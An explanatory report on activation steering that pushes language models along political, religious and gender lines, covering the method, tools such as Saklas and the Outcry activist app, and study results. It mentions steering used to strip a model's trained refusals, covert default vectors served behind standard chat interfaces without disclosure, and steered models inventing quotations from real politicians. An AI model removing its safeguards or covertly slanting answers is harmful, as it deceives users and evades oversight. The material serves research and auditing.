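# Steering language models along political, religious and gender lines

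## What is a steering vector, and how does it push a model's politics?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside the model while it runs. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and at every step it holds long lists of numbers that encode the text so far. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to one of these lists, number by number, shifts the output toward some property, such as cheerfulness, flattery, refusal of requests, or a position on the political left or right. The parameters the model learned in training and the user's question stay the same.

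In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta, for a statement about immigration. With a vector pushing toward the liberal end, the model wrote of a struggle for "a more inclusive and equitable society for all". With the vector reversed and the same prompt, it wrote that immigration "should be based on merit". The researchers proposed the technique as a way to audit and adjust a model's slant, and warned that a company could also use it to serve slanted answers without public discussion.

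### From text to activations

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In Llama-2-7b-chat, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Part of each correction comes from attention heads, which carry information from other tokens in the text. The rest comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the more probable that token is as the next one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

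An activation is the list of numbers at a given layer. Every later layer works from the running total, so a change at layer 13 affects all the layers above it and, through them, the choice of the next word.

An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many concepts correspond to such lines, so that moving the point one way along a line makes the text more truthful, for example, or more positive in tone. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which researchers have found directions. Politics seems to have one too, at least in small models. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) examined activations from layer 28 of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for left,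 center and right texts on globalization and the economy. The three groups fell roughly in order along one dominant direction. But the centrist texts formed a band running across that line, so a single left-right coordinate misses much of the variation among them.

### Building the vector

To find a direction, researchers compare activations for contrastive pairs, each made of two texts that differ mainly in the property they care about. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made their pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang; option A is yes and option B is no. They ran the question through the model twice, once with the letter A at the end and once with B, recorded the activation at the letter each time, and subtracted one from the other.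 The subtraction cancels the effect of the shared wording and leaves the difference between consenting and declining, plus noise, including the difference between the letters themselves. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise, provided that the behavior is option A about as often as option B.

For a political vector, the same subtraction uses texts from the two sides:

v = (mean activation for right-leaning texts) − (mean activation for left-leaning texts)

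Steering is then a single addition at a chosen layer, repeated as the model writes:

h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the model's activation, h′ is the activation after the change, and α is the steering strength, a number the user picks.

As a simplified example, suppose activations had three entries instead of 4,096. The right-leaning texts average (0, 1, 2) and the left-leaning texts average (2, 1, 0), so v = (0, 1, 2) − (2, 1, 0) = (−2, 0, 2). The middle entry of v is zero because the two groups do not differ there. If the model's activation partway through an answer is (1, 1, 1), adding αv with α = 0.5 gives (1, 1, 1) + (−1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 2), the right-leaning average. The sign of α sets the political direction, so the same vector with α = −0.5 gives (2, 1, 0), the left-leaning average.

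Values of α can't be compared directly across studies, because the strength of the push also depends on how long v is and on whether the researchers rescaled it first. Panickssery and colleagues mostly used multipliers of 1 and −1, while Kim and colleagues went up to 30 in each direction, but the larger multipliers did not necessarily push the model harder.

The user also has to choose a layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried them all and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. When they plotted activations for refusing and complying, the two groups overlapped at layer 9 and separated abruptly at layer 10. A common reading is that early layers mostly encode wording, while very late layers leave too little computation for a changed concept to affect the answer much. Consistent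 with this, Kim and colleagues found that political steering had almost no effect from layer 22 upward.

Even a well-built vector can fail to steer a model as intended. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector for corrigibility (willingness to be corrected or modified) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) should also have raised it, but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

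### Where the method came from

In the early 2010s researchers found that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve some analogies. By 2022 they could extract steering vectors from a language model, but each new vector needed its own round of optimization. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which creates a steering vector by subtraction and needs only one pair of prompts. The expanded version, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), gives the example of subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". Adding the resulting vector changed a model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

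The results on harder tests were mixed. When the task was to continue a positive film review in a negative tone, activation addition raised the success rate from about 21% to 40%, but it made the text much less fluent, and several other methods had higher success rates.

The same year, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steered a model toward truthful answers by changing selected attention heads. Andy Zou and colleagues, also in 2023, proposed a broader program called representation engineering. *REVEAL* (2026) describes it as pairing "reading" (finding how a model encodes a concept) with "control" (changing the model's behavior through that encoding). Contrastive activation addition followed in December 2023 and appeared at a conference in 2024. Its main advance on Turner's method was averaging over many pairs. Applying these techniques to politics required political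 data but almost no change to the techniques themselves.

### Political labels

The Political Compass Test is a popular forced-choice questionnaire of 62 statements. Respondents must strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each one, and their answers place them on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers use the test to score models, and its statements can also supply contrastive pairs. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) turned each statement into two opposing prompts, either by rewriting it by hand or by attaching agreement and disagreement to it.

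They then kept only pairs whose two texts scored low on a measure of similarity in meaning. This is nearly the opposite of Panickssery's design, where the two texts differ by a single letter. Texts that differ in many ways may give a strong contrast, but the subtraction can then include differences in topic and phrasing as well as ideology.

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed DW-NOMINATE, which is based on votes instead of stated opinions. It uses records of who voted yea, voted nay or abstained on each bill, and fits a statistical model that places each lawmaker to predict those votes. The first dimension runs from −1, most liberal, to 1, most conservative. A lawmaker can therefore score as a moderate regardless of how their speeches sound. The scores cover only members of the US Congress and presidents, which is one reason so much of the research concerns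 American politics. How well either measure captures a language model's stance is disputed.

### Probes, attention heads and sparse autoencoders

With numerical scores there is no need to sort texts into two piles. Kim and colleagues wrote one prompt for each of the 552 people in their data, the members of the 116th Congress plus the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and supplied the opening words of the answer. They recorded the activations and trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from activations. Theirs was a linear regression:

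predicted score = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

where x is the activation and θ is the list of weights that the regression learns. The weights form a vector of the same length as x, and the predicted score rises fastest when x moves in the direction of θ. So θ can itself serve as the steering vector. The team also trained a more flexible, non-linear probe, which could have followed a curve if ideology lay along one. In Llama-2-7b-chat the best linear probe ranked lawmakers with a correlation of 0.854 to their true order, and the best non-linear probe managed 0.855. A straight line was enough.

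Nadeem and colleagues also used the weights of a probe, a classifier that separates left from right, and scaled them to length 1. They labeled the left-leaning prompts as positive, so adding their vector pushes the model left, whereas adding Kim's pushes it right.

Probe weights and mean differences usually point in somewhat different directions. The mean difference joins the centers of the two groups and doesn't account for the spread within each group. A probe gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within each group, because they predict the label poorly. This makes the probe better for prediction but not necessarily for steering, since an entry that helps predict a politician's score may have little influence on what the model writes.

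The change can also go into attention heads instead of the residual stream. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all, and many of them may have nothing to do with the concept in question. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head of an earlier model, LLaMA-7B, to tell true answers from false ones. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They ranked the heads and steered only the top few, in order to disturb the model as little as possible. The formula for each chosen head is

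x′ = x + α·σ·θ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along the direction, a measure of how much they normally vary. Scaling by σ keeps the push in proportion to each head's usual range. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised truthfulness on a standard test from 32.5% to 65.1%. Kim and colleagues took over this recipe for politics and changed between 16 and 96 heads at a time.

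All of these methods start from labels. A sparse autoencoder does without them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of parts from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes nearly all the f values to zero for any given text, so only a handful of parts, called features, are active at once. Researchers then name each feature, perhaps "gun rights" or "labor unions", based on the texts that activate it. To steer, they add α·d for the chosen feature, or they "clamp" the feature by holding its f at a fixed high value. Anthropic demonstrated clamping on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, with a public version that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. The naming is the weak point, because nothing in the training ensures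 that a feature corresponds to a political concept, and a feature that responds to conservative texts may also respond to other things.

### Removing a direction

Ablation takes a direction out of the activation instead of pushing along it. First scale v to length 1 and call the result u. Then multiply h and u entry by entry and add up the products. This sum, written h·u, measures how far h lies along the direction. Ablation subtracts that part:

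h′ = h − (h·u)u

In the toy case, u is (−1, 0, 1) divided by the square root of 2. Ablation turns both the right-leaning average (0, 1, 2) and the left-leaning average (2, 1, 0) into (1, 1, 1). This removes the difference between the two sides, which is why ablation appeals to people who want to remove bias.

The result lands exactly halfway between the two sides only because of the numbers in this example. If we add 3 to the last entry of both averages, the right becomes (0, 1, 5) and the left becomes (2, 1, 3), but the vector v doesn't change. Ablation now sends both sides to (2.5, 1, 2.5), while the point halfway between the two averages is (1, 1, 4). The formula sets the reading along the direction to zero, which isn't necessarily the political center.

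### Why too strong a push produces gibberish

Before a model converts its final activation into word probabilities, it rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose, in the toy case, that α is 100. The state (1, 1, 1) becomes (−199, 1, 201). The state (3, 1, 0), which might come from a different question, becomes (−197, 1, 200). Rescaled to length 1, both are (−0.70, 0.00, 0.71) to two decimal places, because the steering vector is so large that almost no trace of the question remains.

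*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as the steering strength α grows in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the word probabilities approach a fixed pattern that depends only on the steering vector, and a few tokens dominate. At α = 200, a vector for joy put words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next words. The paper also shows that, in a simplified model, most words tied to the target concept become more likely up to some value of α and then less likely, while unrelated words peak earlier. Between these peaks is a range where the concept comes through and the text still makes sense. Experiments on eleven language models broadly matched the theory. But the best α differs from prompt to prompt, so a setting that works for a question on taxes may be too weak or too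 strong for one on abortion.

The text breaks down in several ways. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that some models repeated one word ("contentment contentment") while others became incoherent, with Qwen2.5 switching to Chinese. In Kim's political experiments, fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent when α was above 30 or below −30. At −50, an essay on abortion by Mistral-7b began repeating "or are not able to work".

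Weak steering also damages the model slightly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that when α is near zero, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of α, so doubling α roughly quadruples the damage. Weak steering can still raise scores on particular tests. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that some weak vectors improved results on unrelated tasks, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. They took this as a sign that the concepts are entangled inside the model. A political vector could similarly have unintended effects.

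### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting and fine-tuning are more familiar ways to change a model's slant. Prompting puts an instruction into the text, such as "answer as a conservative would", and relies on the model to follow it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its parameters. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, without adding to the prompt or changing the parameters. Researchers can adjust its strength by degrees and switch it off by setting α to zero. It also takes less computation than fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two.

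The evidence is mixed on whether steering works better than prompting. Panickssery and colleagues reported that, for most behaviors, a vector added to the effect of a prompt with little loss of general knowledge. Later, broader comparisons are less favorable to steering. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two small Gemma models from Google. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than their best prompting method without also causing more side effects. On the smaller model, the plain mean difference raised the concept score, which runs from 0 to 2, by 0.31, while prompting raised it by 0.96 and harmed fluency far less. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reported a coherence score of 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, although steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits.

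Yang's concepts came from a general list and were not political stances, so the ranking may not hold exactly for politics. Still, a one-sentence instruction will usually work as well for someone who only wants a partisan answer. A vector makes more sense for someone who wants to adjust the slant by degrees, keep it out of the prompt, or study how the model encodes politics. Using one requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer a model only through a website or API do not normally provide.

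## Who can do this with tools available today?

Anyone who can install a program and download a model can steer that model, and at least one website lets people do it without installing anything. Most of the software is free. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so only the companies that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can steer those models.

### Libraries, programs and a website

A well-known tool is repeng, a small Python library by Theia Vogel for people who can program a little. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) introduced a library with more built in, including contrastive pairs on racial, gender and religious stereotypes. It can also generate new pairs from two opposing phrases and color each word of a text by how closely the model's activation at that word aligns with a chosen vector. EasySteer is another library for changing activations.

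*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents an IBM toolkit for developers who want to compare methods. It puts prompting, fine-tuning, activation steering and control over word selection behind one interface, so that a developer can combine them or run the same test at a range of strengths. To improve instruction-following, one demonstration increased a small Qwen model's attention to the instructions in its prompt. Beyond a strength of about 10 to 15, the model wrote worse and followed the instructions less well.

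Neuronpedia (2026) runs in a browser. Visitors choose a sparse autoencoder feature or a custom vector, set its strength and talk to the altered model. They can search more than 50 million features and vectors by description. The site's catalog includes Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are much larger than the models in most political steering experiments.

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* reports that even a browser page can overwhelm people with options. The design project built a simpler interface on a version of Llama 3.1 8B hosted by the company Goodfire. In its user tests, creating personas was the most valuable use for laypeople.

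Steering has also started to appear in programs that people install for other reasons. Goedecke's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* describes DwarfStar 4, a program by the developer antirez that runs only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the user's own machine. The first release included steering, but it did little more than make answers longer or shorter. Goedecke thought the model might be good enough for engineers to choose for local coding work. If so, many of them would have a steerable model for the first time.

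### Saklas and the typed-in axis

*Saklas* requires the least political or technical knowledge. a9lim (2026) released it with 21 ready-made axes, three of them labeled "cultural": religious to secular, traditional to progressive, and masculine to feminine. The user names one end of an axis and a strength, and the model starts to lean that way. A later release, which runs on a MacBook, has 26 axes, including individualist to collectivist, and adds a browser interface.

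Neither version comes with a left-right axis, but users can make one by typing a name for each end, such as "socialist" and "libertarian". The model then lists nine areas in which the two ends would differ and writes five contrastive pairs for each, and the program computes a direction from these 45 pairs. The user needs no speeches, voting records or questionnaire, but the resulting vector would reflect whatever the model associates with the two names.

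The process can go wrong without warning. When one end of an axis is more specific than the other, the model sometimes swaps the two sides while writing the pairs, and the vector then pushes the opposite way from its label. Two axes with different names can also be nearly the same. On one Gemma model, a9lim found a similarity of 0.78 between "creative" and "hallucinating", where 1 means an identical direction. In the first version, steering strengths from 0.3 to 0.6 gave coherent steered text, but those above 0.8 gave gibberish.

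Saklas had three stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) on April 21, 2026, twelve days after a9lim created its GitHub page, and no one had copied the code to develop it further. It is evidence of how much one developer can package for other people, but not of how many people steer models.

### Outcry, an activist's slider

Outcry, a chatbot for political activists, has a control that makes its advice more radical. Gizmodo's *Occupy Wall Street Co-Founder Built an AI App to Help Activists* identifies the chatbot's maker as Micah White, who also writes under the name Micah Bornfree. Nearly everything known about the control comes from him.

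Bornfree turned to steering after trying more familiar methods. The project began in 2023 as a custom prompt on an OpenAI model. In *Outcry in Code*, he says that a later web version gave GPT-4.1 a 4,500-word system prompt, which is a set of instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation. He then fine-tuned smaller models on activist writing, partly because commercial ones refused some of the work. In a talk, *On the Coming Wave of Activist AIs*, he recalls asking ChatGPT how to persuade an apathetic 20-year-old woman from a Republican family to vote Democrat. ChatGPT declined to help with targeted persuasion. The app now runs offline on iPhones, iPads and Macs.

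In *The Geometry of Revolution*, Bornfree describes building the vector by having the model answer the same political questions in the roles of two characters, an insurrectionary anarchist and an electoral reformist. He averaged the difference in activations over 40 question pairs. He then kept the 512 of the vector's 4,096 entries that best separated the two characters and set the others to zero, which he says let him apply the vector more strongly before the text became incoherent. He applies the vector at layer 17 of 36, and its file takes up 16 kilobytes, about what 4,096 numbers need at four bytes each.

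A steering vector applied all the time would also push answers about bread recipes toward revolution. To prevent this, Bornfree used a method that Lee, Padhi and colleagues at IBM and the University of Pennsylvania introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024). The method steers a model only when its activations meet a condition. In IBM's demonstration, *CAST*, a model is set up to refuse legal questions but still answer requests for stories about cats and dogs. Outcry steers only when the talk is political. At each token, the program measures how similar the activation is to a second vector that represents politics as a topic, and it leaves the activation unchanged if the similarity is below 0.08.

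Bornfree writes that the model suggests community gardens and mutual aid with the slider at 0%, and talks of "calls to arms" and illusions that are falling apart at 80%. The vector is off at 0%, so the first answer is the fine-tuned model's default. Although the reformist character helped to define the vector, by this account raising the slider moves the model from its default toward insurrection, and no setting pushes it toward reform.

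There is little evidence that the slider works as described. The essay describes the model's answers but doesn't measure the effect. On the app's engineering page, *Outcry*, micahwhite1 says that weak steering behind the topic gate gives users a "radicalism dial" without measurably increasing harm, but the page also lists the steering layer's magnitude as fixed, which is hard to reconcile with a slider. The result the page highlights comes from another component, a set of trained vectors meant to raise the model's "wellbeing". Bornfree reports in *The Week Outcry Woke Up* that this component raised a wellbeing index from 0.85 to 0.95 over 20 conversations, which has no bearing on politics. The engineering page withholds the base model's name, so outsiders can't rebuild the system exactly. There appears to be no independent test of the slider.

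Bornfree also concludes more than his data support. He found almost no correlation between the revolutionary vector and the vector for political topics, and inferred that ideology is separate from subject matter. But two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the low correlation is weak evidence for that separation.

Still, one activist put a political steering vector into an app that anyone with a recent iPhone can download, and doing this takes less and less skill. When a reader asked how to apply a related technique, which adds a missing concept to a local model, Bornfree suggested pasting his write-up into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and letting it guide the work.

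### The need for open weights

As Goedecke points out, only OpenAI can find or offer steering vectors for its GPT models. Everyone else needs a model with downloadable weights, or a host such as Neuronpedia that runs one and lets users steer it.

People limited to open-weight models now give up less quality than they once did. Goedecke writes that until very recently no open-weight model was strong enough to be worth steering, and suggests that DeepSeek-V4-Flash could rival the weaker of the leading models at coding.

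Most people who steer a model at home will use a weaker one, because it has to fit on their machine. Outcry's phone model takes up about 3 gigabytes of memory, and Bornfree concedes that local models are less intelligent than commercial ones, though he prefers his own model's answers on activism. An organization with servers can use larger models. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes steering a Llama model with 90 billion parameters, and UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that the same research team also worked with DeepSeek. Size alone therefore doesn't prevent steering, although the detailed evidence on political steering still comes mostly from small models.

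### What does a vector add to a prompt?

For most purposes, a prompt works better than a steering vector. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested steering methods on two small Gemma 2 models with 500 concepts per test. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it responded to the instruction and whether it read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that expressed the concept but ignored the instruction would score zero. Prompting came first and fine-tuning second. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than the difference between two means, and the only vector method that came near prompting needed training of its own. A bad choice of steering strength is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers picked the best setting for each concept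 on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half.

Newer comparisons, including Yang and colleagues', have mostly agreed. Personality may be an exception. One study described earlier found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality, and Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* found that adding a vector was the only activation method that could reliably both strengthen and weaken all five traits tested in small Llama models. A political outlook may behave more like a personality than like a topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but none of these comparisons tested political outlooks.

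Steering vectors beat prompts most clearly in the experiment closest to this subject. Siddique and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on 150 prompts designed to draw out stereotypes, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10.

| Stereotypes about | No intervention | One-sentence prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Gender | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Religion | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

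The prompt was a single polite request for a fair and unbiased answer, so a longer one might have closed some of the gap. The ratings also covered only stereotyping. In the published example, the user asks for a story about a stereotypical Black man, and the steered model declines to write it. A refusal like that scores well here but would have scored lower on *AXBENCH* because it doesn't follow the instruction.

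### How far prompts can move a model's politics

Prompts can change even commercial models' answers a lot. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 personas on seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. The personas were 70 to 250 words long and ranged from moderate to extreme versions of left, right, libertarian and authoritarian. Each model answered 70 forced-choice questions ten times with each persona in its system prompt and ten times with no persona, for a total of 63,700 answers.

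The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. The persona figures are high partly because the researchers wrote the personas to span the political range, but they would have been lower if the models had resisted. Under the most authoritarian persona, the average score on a 100-point scale from authority to liberty fell from about 56 to about 6, and all seven models crossed the midpoint. When the researchers explicitly allowed refusals in a smaller test, the refusal rate was only 1.19%.

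The prompts could shift the models only so far. In five of the seven models, the most radical left-wing persona produced a less left-wing economic score than the middle version did. The models also tended to pair left-wing economics with progressive social views and right-wing economics with traditional ones, even when prompted for a different mix. Bućan and colleagues argue that such limits come from the model itself, and that removing them would take fine-tuning, retraining or a change to the activations. Removing them would be a real advantage for steering, but the researchers couldn't test this because they had no access to the models' activations. Their format may also exaggerate the shifts, because it required the models to pick one label and left no room for a hedged answer.

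*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh et al., January 2026) seems at first to contradict the audit. The researchers asked nine models about 24 disputes, most of them outside American politics. They recorded each model's stance on a direct question, then tried four ways to shift it: a brief argument for the other side, arguments for both sides, a reversed question and a translation into a local language. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these changed the stance. Mistral-7B shifted on 19 issues and Grok-3-mini on five. No model shifted on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the 2017 blockade of Qatar was justified. DeepSeek's answers on Tibet and the South China Sea stayed in line with the Chinese government's position.

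Bućan's prompts assigned the model a role, while Alali's gave it a reason to change its stance or reworded the question. Models readily take on a role, but a one-line argument often doesn't change their stance. Alali and colleagues didn't try role prompts, and no one has shown whether a steering vector would change the stances that stayed fixed.

Among the models that could answer translated questions, the language of the question had a stronger effect than argument did. GPT-4o-mini favored Greece in the dispute over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Turkey when asked in Turkish. People can therefore shift a model's politics unintentionally through the language they write in.

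### Reasons to use a vector anyway

Since a paragraph of instructions can turn GPT-5 into an authoritarian, the case for vectors rests on narrower advantages.

Steering has a small efficiency advantage over prompting. Outcry's gate and vector add one comparison and one addition per token, whereas a 4,500-word system prompt takes up room in every conversation. But the model can process a fixed prompt once and store the result. Outcry's own app does this with its system prompt, which the vector didn't replace.

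A vector is easier to undo than fine-tuning. Goedecke relays antirez's point that changing a model's weights can damage its abilities more than a vector applied only when needed. Antirez and other commenters also noted that steering can remove a model's trained refusals, which prompting often can't do. Someone who wants partisan material that a model declines to write might therefore use steering to remove the refusals, without using a political vector. Fine-tuning is better for supplying knowledge. Outcry learned about organizing from its training on activist texts, and the vector only changes the spirit in which it answers.

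A vector can also act on every token, while a prompt is at the start of a conversation that may grow very long. Steering should therefore last longer than prompting, but evidence for this is missing. Bućan and colleagues measured where a persona places a model at the start of a conversation, but didn't test whether the model stays there as the conversation continues.

Fine control is a stronger argument for steering. A slider offers many more steps than the words "moderate" and "radical" in a prompt, and saklas can apply a vector only to the final answer, leaving the model's preliminary reasoning unsteered. But the steps may be uneven, and the usable range is narrow. An operator can also make a prompt selective by writing "when the user asks about politics".

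Of steering's advantages, concealment matters most to people other than the operator. Saklas can act as a server that imitates the interfaces of OpenAI and Ollama, a popular program for running local models, so ordinary chat programs can connect to it without modification. The operator can set a default vector for every request, and people using those programs would see no sign of it unless the operator told them. Outcry's users set the slider themselves, but Bornfree acknowledges that the technique works just as well "without consent, without disclosure". Companies often hide their system prompts too, but users can sometimes get a model to repeat one. A vector adds no instructions to the conversation for the model to repeat.

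## What has been found when researchers steer models left and right?

In models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering with a political-stance vector usually shifts text in the intended direction. This is a tendency across many answers, and individual answers often don't follow it. Some keep the same position and change only the argument for it, and others attribute invented statements to real people.

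### Lawmakers, news outlets and essays

Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a single left-right direction, using the voting scores of 552 American politicians. They fitted a separate probe to every attention head in three models with 7 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They trained each probe on half of the politicians and used it to predict the scores of the other half, then swapped the halves. In Llama, the best head's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual scores, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, and the best heads in Mistral and Vicuna did about the same. Averaging the 32 best heads raised the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.89 in all three models. Non-linear probes brought no consistent gain in any of the three models.

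Because there were about a thousand heads, one might have predicted the politicians' scores well by chance. To check this, the researchers shuffled the scores randomly among the politicians and retrained the probes. The best correlations fell to about 0.15.

A more serious worry was that the models had memorized the politicians' voting scores, since each prompt contained little besides a name and the scores were probably in the training data. So the team took the probes it had trained on politicians and applied them, unchanged, to prompts that asked for a statement from one of 400 American news outlets. It compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels place outlets on a scale from left to right. The correlations were 0.80 for Llama, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. A memorized list of congressional scores therefore can't be the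 full explanation, but the models may still have relied on a broader memory of political reputations, since the politics of outlets such as Fox News are also well known.

To steer the models, the team added the probe weights to the most predictive heads and asked for statements on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech. It began the statements with "I believe that", which pushed the model to offer an opinion. The team generated one short essay for each combination of three models, nine issues, six choices for the number of heads and seven strengths from −30 to 30, for a total of 1,134. It stopped at 30 to avoid incoherent text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the slant of each essay on a seven-point scale. Ten Americans of mixed party loyalties also rated 21 of Llama's essays, and their average came close to GPT-4o's ratings.

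When the researchers steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 in Llama, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Squaring these correlations shows that steering strength is associated with roughly 37% of the variation in slant in Llama and 15% in the other two. The rest reflects the issue and other differences between the essays. Without steering, all three models wrote essays that fell, on average, on the liberal side of the scale.

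Vicuna had the best single probe but the weakest steering, possibly in part because many of its most predictive heads are in late layers. Five of its ten most predictive heads are in layer 22 or above, compared with one of Llama's, and steering those layers barely works in Llama (a correlation of −0.02, against 0.54 for the earlier layers). Late heads may encode a politician's ideology clearly but act too late to change what the model writes.

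Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. It had less effect on free speech and trust in science, and the researchers suggest this may be because opinions on those topics vary less. Steering also changed the length of the essays, which the vector was not meant to alter (an off-target effect). Essays on gun control and climate change were much longer when the vector pushed left than when it pushed right.

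Some individual essays were less consistent than the averages. When steered right at a strength of 20, Llama wrote that people should be able to marry someone of their choice, regardless of gender, and then, in the next sentence, that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

The team also tested Llama on the 2023 United Auto Workers strike and the ADVANCE Act, a law that supports nuclear power. Both came after Llama's training data ended, and the team gave the model a neutral list of facts about each. Llama called the strike "a powerful display of solidarity" when steered left and "unnecessary" when steered right. It wrote in support of the ADVANCE Act in both cases, but cited the climate crisis and marginalized communities when steered left, and energy security and the danger of relying on Russia and China when steered right. The correlation between steering strength and political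 slant was close to 0.48 for both events, with only 21 essays per event. Kim and colleagues conclude that the vector captures more than phrases the model had memorized about old controversies.

### Steering with politicians' tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) objects that the voting scores in Kim's approach place politicians on a scale but don't measure how partisans talk. Tam instead uses 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, labeled only by party. The model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, correctly identified the party of a tweet's author 64.4% of the time when simply asked.

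Its activations held much more information. Tam trained a probe at every layer and scored each one by its AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The AUC was not far above 0.5 in the first few layers and had passed 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18, where Tam later steered the model, it reached 0.945, or 0.935 on a more cautious estimate using tweets outside the probe's training set.

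The difference between the average Republican and average Democratic activations scored only 0.715 at the same layer. Tam takes the gap between this score and the probe's as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension, but the probe is also a single direction, and it separates the parties very well. The gap also doesn't show that the mean difference would steer badly, because Tam steered only with the probe.

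Tam then gave the model 150 openings on contested issues and pushed its activations toward one party or the other by 15 to 30% of the activations' length. Tam sorts the changes into three patterns and gives examples of each but no counts, so it is unclear how common each pattern was.

In some completions, the stance reversed with the direction of steering. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive insurance for every American when steered left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right.

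In other cases, steering changed the vocabulary and tone in which the model presented similar content. The model described Senator Bernie Sanders as "a champion of the working class" when steered left and placed him on "the radical left" when steered right.

The third pattern was fabrication, which Tam considers the most harmful to society. The model attributed the line about a nightmare for taxpayers to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman from Alabama, along with a prediction that taxes would rise by 20 to 30%. Brooks is a real person whose politics roughly fit the quotation, but Tam could find no record of the statement. The model produced it at the lowest steering strength in the experiment. When steered left, it attributed statements to Anthony Fauci and other well-known doctors.

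Steering may not be the only cause of these inventions. When Tam removed the partisan direction, the model still made up a newspaper byline for the legal commentator Jonathan Turley. The published examples also leave out unsteered completions, so readers can't tell how often the model would have invented a source anyway. An unfinished sentence about Medicare may be enough to make the model write in the style of a news article. But the vector did influence whom the model quoted, and an invented quotation from a suitable politician is harder to spot than a random error.

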